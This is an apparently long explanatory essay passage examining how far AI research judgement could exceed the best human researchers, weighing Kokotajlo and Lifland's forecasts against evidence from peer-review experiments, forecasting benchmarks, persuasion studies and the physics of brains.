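| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.93 | 36% |
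| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.52 | 1.02 | 29% |

Whether the same researchers appear to show diminishing returns depends on how ability and gains are measured. With each tenfold increase in rarity, the percentage gain shrinks, which looks like diminishing returns, but the amount added grows slightly. With each additional SD, the percentage gain is a constant 50 per cent.

Terviö faced this problem in the Finnish data and checked the curve in several units. The curve got steeper at the top whether he ranked earnings or measured them in euros, but the steepening was more visible in euros because the gaps between the highest earners are large.

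Rescaling ability scores doesn't change whether abler people achieve more, provided the order of the people stays the same. A true plateau, where further ability adds nothing, would also remain. Test scores are therefore much better suited to studying whether there is a plateau than whether returns diminish. To study diminishing returns, researchers first have to say what they are counting as input and output, such as hours saved per extra unit of computing power.

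### Spearman's law is about something else

Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which sounds like support for a plateau, is the psychologist Charles Spearman's proposal that scores on different mental tests are less closely related among very able people than among others. Someone of ordinary ability who is good at maths is likely to be good with words too, but a brilliant mathematician may be a much less remarkable writer.

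Under Spearman's law of diminishing returns, correlations between abilities weaken as general ability rises. The law doesn't describe how much an extra unit of mathematical ability adds to a mathematician's work, which could stay constant or even grow. Weiss and colleagues explain that some researchers used the law to justify the threshold hypothesis, but it gives no reason why the link between intelligence and creativity should change abruptly at a particular level.

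The law does matter for research judgement in another way. If abilities are less closely correlated at the top, the person with the best general reasoning may not have the best research taste, and evidence about one is a weaker guide to the other. Among the gifted children Lubinski and Benbow studied, some of those in the top 1 in 10,000 for maths were even better with words, while others were only around the top 1 per cent for verbal ability. Some of this spread arises because a child needed only one extreme score to qualify for the study, so it isn't clean evidence for the law.

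### Where the observations stop

People who scored at the 1-in-10,000 level as children, about 3.7 SDs above the average, still achieved more than those in the groups below them. The benefits of general reasoning ability therefore show no sign of levelling off up to that point. If research judgement is similar, even the best researchers would achieve more with better judgement. The study provides little evidence about higher levels of ability, partly because some of the children got full marks on the SAT at 12, so their scores couldn't distinguish between them.

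A curve that is still rising at the most able person tested might continue for a long way or flatten immediately afterwards, and the data would be the same either way. An outcome measure can also reach its limit before the benefits of ability do. Just over half of the most able group had a doctorate, so even a far more able group couldn't double that share.

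## Does the human spread imply much room above the best person?

Kokotajlo and Lifland think research judgement can keep improving far beyond the best human. They claim AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, without counting any advantage in coding. Such an AI could learn as much from one experiment as the best researcher learns from 1,000.

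Their argument starts from the wide spread of taste among humans. For example, their survey found a 3.25-fold gap between the median and the best researcher at a leading AI company. They add that returns don't seem to diminish sharply at the top of the human range, and that they have no reason to believe humans are near the limits of general intelligence. If all this is right, there should be a lot of room above the best person.

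The premises don't imply a particular ceiling, since they fit one five times above the best human as well as one 1,000 times above. The best company researcher is 3.25 times above the median, and reaching 1,000 would take almost six more steps of that size (3.25 to the sixth power is about 1,180). The survey covers only one such step.

### Lindy's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the room above the best person by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. For example, a pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for several days will probably be there for several more. They suggest that the best research ability any human could have may be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers.

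They call this "highly speculative". The only claim they make with any confidence is that the distribution probably doesn't happen to end exactly at the highest point anyone has measured.

Even this modest claim needs some support, because a ceiling can determine how good the best person is. Millions of people play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, so the best player is exactly at the ceiling. If research were like this, many people would be tied for first place, but the forecasters' survey of twelve people found little sign of that. The modest claim is therefore reasonable, though the direct evidence for it is thin.

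The stronger claim is that the best possible human is "as far" above today's best researchers as those researchers are above their peers. Research taste has no obvious zero to measure from, so the room this implies depends on who the peers are. If they are the median researchers at a leading company, the extra room is a factor of 3.25. If they are the median AI researchers worldwide, it is a factor of 10 to 33, based on the forecasters' guesses. If they are average people, who Kokotajlo and Lifland say basically couldn't do AI research at all, the factor is too large to be meaningful.

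Lindy's law also assumes a power law, a distribution in which the chance of lasting twice as long is the same at every age. Suppose taste followed a power law that gave the researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, the figure in the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*. About 1 in 27 of the people above any given level would then have at least double that level.

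But the AI Futures model uses a lognormal distribution, in which doubling gets harder towards the top. About 1 in 10 researchers above the median have at least twice the median researcher's taste. Among those in the top thousandth, only about 1 in 900 have at least twice the taste needed to get into that group. The forecasters' later assumption therefore fits poorly with their earlier analogy.

### A thousand Earths, or a million

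Kokotajlo and Lifland infer that among the people of 1,000 or a million Earths, someone would have substantially better research taste than anyone alive today. They guess that this person would be about 10 times better, able to make the same algorithmic progress with a tenth of the resources for experiments.

They give no arithmetic for the guess. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses the slope from their later model, in which each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5 (3.7 times at 3.1 SDs).

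The best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.24 SDs above the average, the best of a million about 4.86 and the best of a billion about 6.09. Making a group of 1,000 people 1,000 times larger therefore moves its best member up by 1.62 SDs, and making it a million times larger moves them up by 2.85. The gains in taste are:

1,000 times more people: 3.7^(1.62/3.1) ≈ 2.0 times

1,000,000 times more people: 3.7^(2.85/3.1) ≈ 3.3 times

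A tenfold gain needs about 5.5 extra standard deviations. To produce it, the group would have to be more than 300 trillion times larger, because people on a bell curve become rarer much faster than they become better.

The result depends on the size of the original group. If today's best researcher is already the best of 8 billion people, the best from 1,000 Earths would be only about 1.5 times as good.

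The answer also depends on how much taste varies, and the figure of 3.7 may understate the variation because AI companies hire selectively. As a rough test, suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers worldwide and the best has 10 to 33 times as much taste as the median researcher. Each standard deviation would then multiply taste by 1.7 to 2.2. The table compares these cases with the power law.

| Assumed spread of taste | Original group | Gain from 1,000 times more people | Gain from 1,000,000 times more |
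|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 3.7 times the median at the 99.9th percentile | 1,000 | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| The same | 8 billion | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Lognormal, best of 100,000 has 10 to 33 times the median | 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.9 times | 3.5 to 6.8 times |
| Power law, 3.7 times the median at the 99.9th percentile | Any size | 4.3 times | 18 times |

Only the power law reaches a factor of 10, at about 56,000 Earths. So the guess isn't absurd, but it needs a fatter tail than the forecasters' later model assumes. A lognormal distribution could also produce a tenfold gain from a millionfold increase in people, from 1,000 to a billion, if each SD multiplied taste by about 2.2. But the researcher at the 99.9th percentile would then have 12 times the median researcher's taste, rather than 3.7 times.

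The survey can't show which tail is right. It compares the median researcher with the best, and a lognormal curve and a power law can both pass through those two points and diverge above them. Nobody has measured research taste five or six SDs above the average, so the bell curve is also a guess there.

The calculation weakens the argument from population size, but it isn't evidence of a lower ceiling. If taste is lognormally distributed, people with far better taste would be possible but extremely rare.

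### From human minds to all possible minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. Evolution gave humans brains of roughly one size and one general design, whereas AI developers can vary the size, architecture and learning algorithm, or combine several kinds of system. The two forecasters think designs much more efficient than the brain probably exist, so AI could eventually go well beyond the best person on a million Earths.

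The calculation about Earths doesn't affect this argument, because it concerns only how humans differ from each other. The fastest sprinter from a million Earths might be slightly faster than ours, but would still be slower than a car.

If a million Earths would give only a 3.3-fold gain, non-human designs would have to supply another factor of about 300 to reach 1,000. On the later model's scale, a mind 1,000 times better than the best human would be more than 16 SDs above them. SDs measure differences among humans, so it is unclear what they mean at that distance. A commenter on the AI Futures post doubted even a much smaller extrapolation, saying they had no idea whether someone nine SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. One of the modellers replied that the model includes limits that make taste grow more slowly than this formula implies, though the formula is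 a good approximation around the human range.

The space of possible minds includes human minds, so its best member must be at least as good at research judgement as the best human. But we can't infer from the size of the space how much better it would be, or whether it would be better at all. That depends partly on how many of the best researchers' mistakes no mind could avoid.

The room above the best person also depends on the quality of the ideas. If 1 in 20 of the best researcher's experiments is useful, and the useful ones are equally informative, choosing perfectly from the same list gives only a factor of 20. Better choosing alone could give a factor of 1,000 only if the best researchers' success rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse. At 1 in 20, the judge would also have to invent experiments 50 times as informative. This may be possible, since a single well-designed experiment can sometimes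 replace years of trial and error.

Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that the gap between human minds and possible minds is hard to reason about. They compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea until it is too deep to stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from the shore.

The forecasters also point out that a multiplier may be the wrong measure. Just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could, AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could. Its speed-up over humans on those discoveries would be infinite, and the forecasters aren't sure how to handle this. The largest multipliers in their scenario are partly a way of averaging such cases with ordinary ones, where AI does the same research faster. Their claim about 1,000-fold better experiment selection is easiest to understand for the ordinary cases.

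### Criticism and later statements

Critics have mostly questioned the speed-ups that Kokotajlo and Lifland derive from better taste, rather than the headroom. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post from April 2025, argues from the rule that the parts of a process which don't speed up limit the whole. If 1 per cent of the work stays as slow as before, the whole can't go more than 100 times faster. The critic accepts that choosing experiments very well can make up for some slowness elsewhere, but argues that very large speed-ups require AI to get around almost every obstacle, and calls this "pricing to perfection".

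One of the forecasters replied that taste multiplies progress and isn't tied to many separate activities. This is a good answer for work that has to be repeated with each experiment, because a better judge needs fewer experiments. It is a weaker answer for work that happens only once. If a project needs 100 weeks of experiments and then a one-week training run, judgement 1,000 times better cuts the total from 101 weeks to 1.1, which makes the project only about 92 times faster. The critic later conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones, but this limit on how much taste can speed up a project doesn't depend on them.

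A commenter whom others in the thread call Ryan asked whether the ceiling on taste could plausibly be so high. Ryan guessed that the median employee of an AI company is 10 times worse at using computing power than the best. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 10 × 10 = 100 times better than that employee. Ryan said this extrapolation looked "quite aggressive", but still thought another factor of 100 reasonable, because nothing appears to slow down within the human range.

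Ryan's reason is one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own premises, so the comment adds little independent support. It does show that the extrapolation is sensitive to the size of the gap, since the same two steps give a factor of about 10 with the survey's gap of 3.25. Ryan's larger gap may also include skill at carrying out experiments, which the 3.25 figure excludes.

The forecasters have since become more explicit about their uncertainty. In a note added to the *Takeoff Forecast* in December 2025, they wrote that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In the post introducing the AI Futures model that month, Kokotajlo called the automation of AI research "a very poorly understood phenomenon". In the model, AI's progress levels off at the limits of intelligence, but these limits usually slow the approach to superintelligence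 only somewhat. That result reflects where the forecasters placed the limits, so it isn't evidence that the limits are high.

The same post uses Lindy's law more cautiously, as a reason to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has. The forecasters say they would not confidently extend their main trend, in the length of coding tasks AI can do, for thirty years. If they treated research taste the same way, the 3.25-fold gap from their survey would support roughly one more gap of that size, not the six needed for a factor of 1,000.

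METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, leaves the question open. It doesn't model taste separately from engineering, and says only that AI could advance faster than predicted if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview released in August 2026 and recorded earlier that year, Lifland said that research taste has a limit, though he expects coding skill to run into bottlenecks sooner. The interviewer suggested that AI might take ages to reach the limits of intelligence, but Lifland said his team expected otherwise. Whether the ceiling is high is a separate question from how quickly AI could reach it, which depends on how fast AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. Lifland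 called that rate of improvement the most important unknown in predicting a very fast takeoff, and said that public research had essentially not studied it.

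## How much can any judge know before an experiment is run?

A researcher who ranks ten experiments is predicting which will be most useful. The room for improvement therefore depends on how well researchers predict now and how well anyone could.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible projects whose true values follow a bell curve. A judge rates them all, and the laboratory runs the one with the highest rating. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true values. A judge with a ρ of 0 does no better than picking at random, and one with a ρ of 1 always picks the best project.

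The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 SDs above the average, so a perfect judge gains 2.5 SDs over an average project. An imperfect judge's favourite also has a rating about 2.5 SDs above the average rating, but part of that is error. On average, its true value is only ρ times as far above the average:

expected gain = ρ × 2.5 SDs

| ρ | Correct choices between two random projects | Gain over an average project | Most that perfect judgement could multiply the gain by |
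|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.75 SD | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1.5 SDs | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2.0 SDs | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 SDs | 1 |

The last column is 1/ρ, whatever the number of projects. It assumes perfect foresight is possible. If irreducible error keeps every judge's ρ at or below 0.8, someone who already has a ρ of 0.6 can raise their gain by at most a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.33).

Many tests of judgement ask which of two projects will turn out better. If values and ratings both follow bell curves, the share of correct answers is:

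accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For a ρ of 0.6, the arcsine is 0.64 radians. Dividing by π and adding 0.5 gives 0.70, so the judge is right 70 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a judge who is right 65 per cent of the time has a ρ of about 0.45, and perfect judgement would slightly more than double their gain. The formula applies to pairs drawn at random, and judges will do worse on pairs chosen because they look equally good.

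Kokotajlo and Lifland think a thousandfold gain is possible. Picking from a fixed list like this one could give that gain only if the best humans had a ρ of 0.001 or less, which means they would choose the better of two projects at most 50.03 per cent of the time. Top researchers are surely better than that, so most of a thousandfold gain would have to come from something other than picking.

Rating more projects does little to make up for rating them less accurately. A judge with a ρ of 0.6 would need to choose from about 40,000 projects to do as well as a perfect judge choosing from 100.

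### What the bound leaves out

A bell curve poorly describes a field in which a few projects matter far more than the rest. Suppose instead that a project one SD better is worth 3 times as much, which is close to the spread of citations among the physics papers in Sinatra and colleagues' study, and that ρ is the correlation between a judge's ratings and the logarithm of value. If the median project is worth 1, a random choice from the list is worth 1.8 on average. The choice of a judge with a ρ of 0.6 is worth about 8, and a perfect judge's about 18. A perfect judge's gain over a random choice is then 2.6 times that of the judge with a ρ of 0.6, compared with 1.7 times under the bell curve. It is about 7 times that of a judge with a ρ of 0.3, compared with 3.3 times.

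Costs also matter, because the bound applies to the gain over an average project. If an average project is worth one SD less than it costs, a judge with a ρ of 0.6 makes a profit of 0.5 SD and a perfect judge makes 1.5 SDs, three times as much. If an average project is worth one SD more than it costs, the profits are 2.5 and 3.5 SDs, so perfect judgement adds only 40 per cent.

A bigger omission is that researchers also come up with projects. Someone with a ρ of 0.6 whose ideas are one SD better than other people's gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 SDs from the best-rated of 100, the same as a perfect judge gets from 100 ordinary ideas. If their ideas were two SDs better, they would do better than a perfect judge choosing from the ordinary list.

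Unpredictability also limits how much a researcher can gain by inventing experiments. Inventing one is in a sense searching a very long list of possible experiments, and the best choice improves slowly as the list grows. A perfect judge's pick from a million ordinary projects would be 4.9 SDs above the average, less than twice as far above it as the pick from 100. A researcher can exceed this limit only by having a better kind of idea, perhaps because they understand why earlier experiments failed.

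Researchers can also run a small pilot before committing to the full experiment. If the pilot is as informative as the judge's original rating, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, combining the two raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.73. The limit on what a judge can know before an experiment therefore depends partly on how much the laboratory is willing to spend on pilots.

### How well expert judges do

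Peer review gives a rough idea of ρ for people assessing machine learning research. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, programme chairs of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers to two committees that decided independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how they split the reviewers at random and divided the senior reviewers by hand so that both committees had the right expertise.

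*Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015) analyses 166 of the papers and reports that one committee would have rejected about 60 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.5 per cent, so the figure would have been 77.5 per cent if the committees had chosen at random. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 10 per cent of its submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again.

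These results imply a ρ if we assume that each committee's score is the paper's quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error both follow bell curves. The 60 per cent figure then gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the two committees' scores. Each committee's correlation with quality is the square root of that, or about 0.6. The 2021 results give about 0.75.

These estimates are probably too high for research judgement. The committees read finished papers, including the results, whereas someone choosing an experiment has only a plan. "Quality" here also means whatever both committees favoured, which could include fashionable topics, so a paper that both accepted may still turn out to be worthless.

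Beygelzimer and colleagues also conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary. The same calculation implies that if the 2014 committees had accepted only 5 per cent of papers, each committee would have rejected about four in five of the papers the other accepted. A laboratory that can run only one large experiment has a similar problem, because errors at the top of its ranking matter most.

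Grant reviewers have the harder job of judging research before it is done. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with what the grants produced. A score one SD worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. If one SD in grant outcomes is a factor of 3, roughly as for the physics papers, the citation figure implies a ρ of only about 0.15.

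Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth, and found that the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be more productive. But rejected applications produce no results to count, so both analyses could compare only funded proposals. Reviewers may be much better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones.

Replication markets test a narrower kind of prediction. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) had psychologists trade contracts that paid out if a published finding held up when another team repeated the study. The final prices predicted the right outcome for 29 of 41 studies (71 per cent). Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects and found that the markets were right 73 per cent of the time. About half the findings had held up, so guessing would have been right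 about 50 per cent of the time.

The error that no judge could avoid is easier to estimate here. Replication teams commonly recruit enough people to detect a real effect of the expected size nine times out of ten. If half the effects are real, someone who knew which ones would predict about 94 per cent of the results correctly and miss the rest because of chance in the replications. The best achievable score is lower, because nobody can learn that much from reading a paper and real effects are often smaller than first reported. It could be anywhere between the traders' score of 73 per cent and 94 per cent.

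A low ρ may therefore mean that the judges are bad and a better judge could improve on them a lot, or that the outcomes are unpredictable and nobody could. A ρ of 0.6 accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in value (0.6 squared), but how much of the other 64 per cent a better judge could account for can't be determined from ρ alone. The NeurIPS experiments help a little, because when two committees reach different verdicts on the same paper, at least one has made an avoidable mistake, provided that papers have a true quality.

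### Are trained people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that in many areas people are already about as good as anyone could be. They accept that machines far outperform humans at chess, but attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant to most real work. For other tasks, they expect "irreducible error" to be high because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people already perform near the limit this sets.

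Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that the predictions aren't fully precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience or badly calibrated probabilities.

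Narayanan and Kapoor don't include research judgement among their examples, and another part of their essay suggests that it may not fit. They say that AI researchers have a long history of crowding around popular ideas, and cite the decades-long neglect of neural networks as an example. If someone could have recognised this mistake at the time, the field was well below the limit of good judgement, but if it was obvious only in hindsight, the example supports their view that the future is hard to predict.

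*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be false. The evidence is stronger against the idea behind the persuasion prediction than against the forecasting one.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

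The debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them by a further 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but these debaters still did worse than the AI.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when the researchers made it write replies of human length at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while an elite debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

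In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects on political opinions had also mostly faded after five to ten months, though the AI was still 1.5 points ahead.

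None of this tests the prediction about persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted experiments in which people give a bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. But the results undermine their reasoning. If skilled people had been close to the limit of persuasion, the AI could not have beaten them by so much. Speed in producing relevant facts limited the debaters, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought this human limitation rarely matters.

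The tie at equal speed fits their view better, because it suggests the AI wasn't much more persuasive per word. An AI system might likewise choose better experiments because it has read every log and paper its laboratory has produced, without understanding any one of them better than a human researcher would.

### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with its own professional forecasters. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Each team's forecast combined those of its members. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for every season with such a comparison. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

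| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The change in the team score between those two seasons was too small to distinguish from chance.

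ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data.

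The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters well ahead on market questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection to the old baseline is sound, and the institute lists it among its own caveats.

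Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price when they answer a market question. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, found in the post *The Copier Line* (2026) that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters had done worse than if they had copied the price. None reliably beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. We should expect this result if markets are already close to the limit of what anyone can know, but it could also mean that nobody has yet built a good enough forecaster, or that the test has too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

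The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are now close. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but the leaderboard is public.

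AI has roughly caught up with trained people at forecasting, and the prediction that it won't meaningfully outperform them has not yet clearly failed. But a tie is weak evidence of a ceiling, because an AI that is about to pass the human limit can have the same score as one that levels off there.

### How much further forecasting could go

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate the limit on forecasting accuracy. It begins with the forecaster Daniel Reeves's argument that the limit is low. In a 2010 study Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets for American football games and film takings had only 3 to 6 per cent less error than simple statistical models, so perhaps most of the remaining error is chance.

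Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and rules for sharing out new players to keep games unpredictable. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat someone who always answers 50 per cent by 0.13 Brier points, whereas prediction markets on sport beat that strategy by only 0.04 points. World events therefore seem much more predictable than sport.

Alexander makes three rough guesses about how far the best possible AI would exceed today's best forecasters, based on past advances in forecasting and chess. The guesses are that the AI would have given an average probability of 54, 56 or 62 per cent to events that happened but that a market had rated at 50 per cent. If its probabilities were well calibrated, it would remove about 8, 12 or 24 per cent of the uncertainty the market left. Alexander stresses how rough these figures are, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond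 top humans at about 70 per cent.

An improvement from 50 to 54 per cent would be valuable to a laboratory that makes thousands of choices, but it would not make research hundreds of times faster. If experiments are about as predictable as world events, and AI only picks among the ideas people already have, these estimates suggest that the ceiling is fairly near the best human performance.

Choosing an experiment also requires a different kind of forecast, in which researchers compare what will happen if they run it with what will happen if they run something else. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls such questions conditional, and reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still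 behind top superforecasters.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the alternatives ever happens. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Some machine learning experiments allow the same kind of comparison, since a team can train two small models that differ in one setting and see which does better. This may make research judgement easier to test and train than political judgement.

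According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it then did. Random errors would include overestimates too, so repeated underestimates suggest that the forecasters are missing something a better judge could learn.

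### When experience is the limit

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut thinks research taste is a collection of rules of thumb for spotting informative experiments, which researchers learn mainly by running experiments and seeing how they turn out. They can learn some of this taste from textbooks and interviews with experts, but much less than from doing the work. On this view, a brilliant newcomer to a field would reason well but have little idea which experiments were worth running.

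Research taste also becomes less reliable as a field moves on, because researchers learned their rules of thumb from problems less and less like the ones they now work on. An AI system that absorbed every textbook and laboratory notebook would get a large one-time boost in judgement, but the boost would wear off unless the system kept learning from new results.

An invented example shows how this could produce a plateau. Suppose a laboratory gains 100 units of taste a year from its experiments and loses 20 per cent of its taste each year as the field moves on. Its taste stops growing at 500 units, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. If the laboratory doubles its experiments, it gains 200 units a year. But if the field moves twice as fast as a result, the laboratory loses 40 per cent a year, and its taste levels off at 500 units again. To get past 500, the laboratory would have to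 learn more from each experiment, or learn things that stay true for longer.

Sourbut sees three ways for an AI system to choose better experiments than people do. It could learn from many more experiments, learn more from each one, or make up for weak taste by thinking about each choice for much longer. Sourbut tentatively expects longer thinking to have sharply diminishing returns until new results arrive. If so, intelligence would help mostly by letting a system learn more from each result.

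Sourbut doesn't claim that this puts the ceiling near human level, and points out that AI has a big advantage in gathering experience. Copies of an AI system can share what they observe directly, while human researchers have to explain what they observe to each other and lose much of it in the process. A thousand copies that each ran one experiment a day and pooled the results would collect as many tactical lessons in a day as a person running one a day collects in four years.

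But they would need chips for a thousand experiments a day. Copying a system creates more researchers but no more computing power, so in a laboratory short of chips, most copies would be waiting to run experiments. Pooling would still help, because every copy could learn from every result. If 200 people each run one experiment a week and absorb the lessons of ten, an AI system that absorbed the lessons of all 200 would gain experience 20 times as fast as any of them from the same experiments. This assumes it learns as much from each result as a person does. Sourbut notes that the usual method of training neural networks seems to need far more examples than people do, though newer ways of learning may narrow the gap.

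Pooling experience is also different from pooling opinions. Averaging several judges' ratings cancels out their errors only if the errors differ, and copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Even with different systems, adding more stops improving the average fairly soon. In the Metaculus spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but adding more and weaker bots made the results worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

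Shared experience helps least with choosing problems. A thousand copies of an AI could work on a thousand research programmes at once and share what they learned, but if it takes two years to find out whether a programme was worth starting, they would still have to wait two years. By then, the field might have changed too much for the lesson to apply.

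## Are humans near the practical limits of general intelligence?

An AI system could have better research judgement than people because it has learned from more experiments, or because it thinks better. How much better it could think depends on how close human minds are to the best that any mind could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no reason to think humans are near the limit. But some neuroscientists, physicists and AI researchers have offered reasons, and if they are right, there may be little room to improve on the best researchers, however widely researchers differ from each other.

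### Energy, wiring and noise

The most concrete reasons to think humans are near the limits come from the physics of the brain. For *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), Douglas Fox asked scientists whether evolution could make a neuron-based brain much cleverer than ours. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, thought adding more and more brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns.

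The human brain is 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories a person burns at rest. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, communication between neurons uses 80 per cent of the energy.

Communication also gets harder as brains grow. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and a larger brain needs longer ones. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Suppose a brain becomes twice as wide, and signals still have to cross it in the same time. The signals must travel twice as fast, so the axons must be about four times as thick and use four times as much energy per millimetre. Since the axons are also twice as long, each uses about eight times as much energy. Real brains avoid much of this increase because they have slower signals and fewer long-distance connections.

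Evolution could instead make neurons smaller and pack them closer together, but thinner axons are noisier. An axon carries a signal by opening ion channels, which are protein valves that heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that these random openings hardly matter, but in a very thin one, a single random opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

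These limits are real, but evolution has overcome similar ones before. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, but in primates they barely grow, which lets humans fit about 100 billion neurons into a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain. Anyone who had studied only rodents would have put the limit on intelligence far too low. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit, but expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain.

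Most of these limits don't apply to data centres, which don't have to fit inside a skull or through a birth canal. A signal travels a kilometre through optical fibre in about 5 microseconds, while even a very fast axon takes about a millisecond to carry a signal 10 centimetres. Energy is also less of a constraint. A person uses about 100 watts, according to If Anyone Builds It's *But won’t we run out of data*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI. A 100-megawatt data centre therefore uses as much power as a million people. Chips have problems with noise too, but engineers can start again with a new design, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts.

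### What evolution was selecting for

A second argument is that intelligence helped humans so much that natural selection must have kept increasing it until the drawbacks of more intelligence outweighed the benefits. On this view, humans are roughly at the point of diminishing returns.

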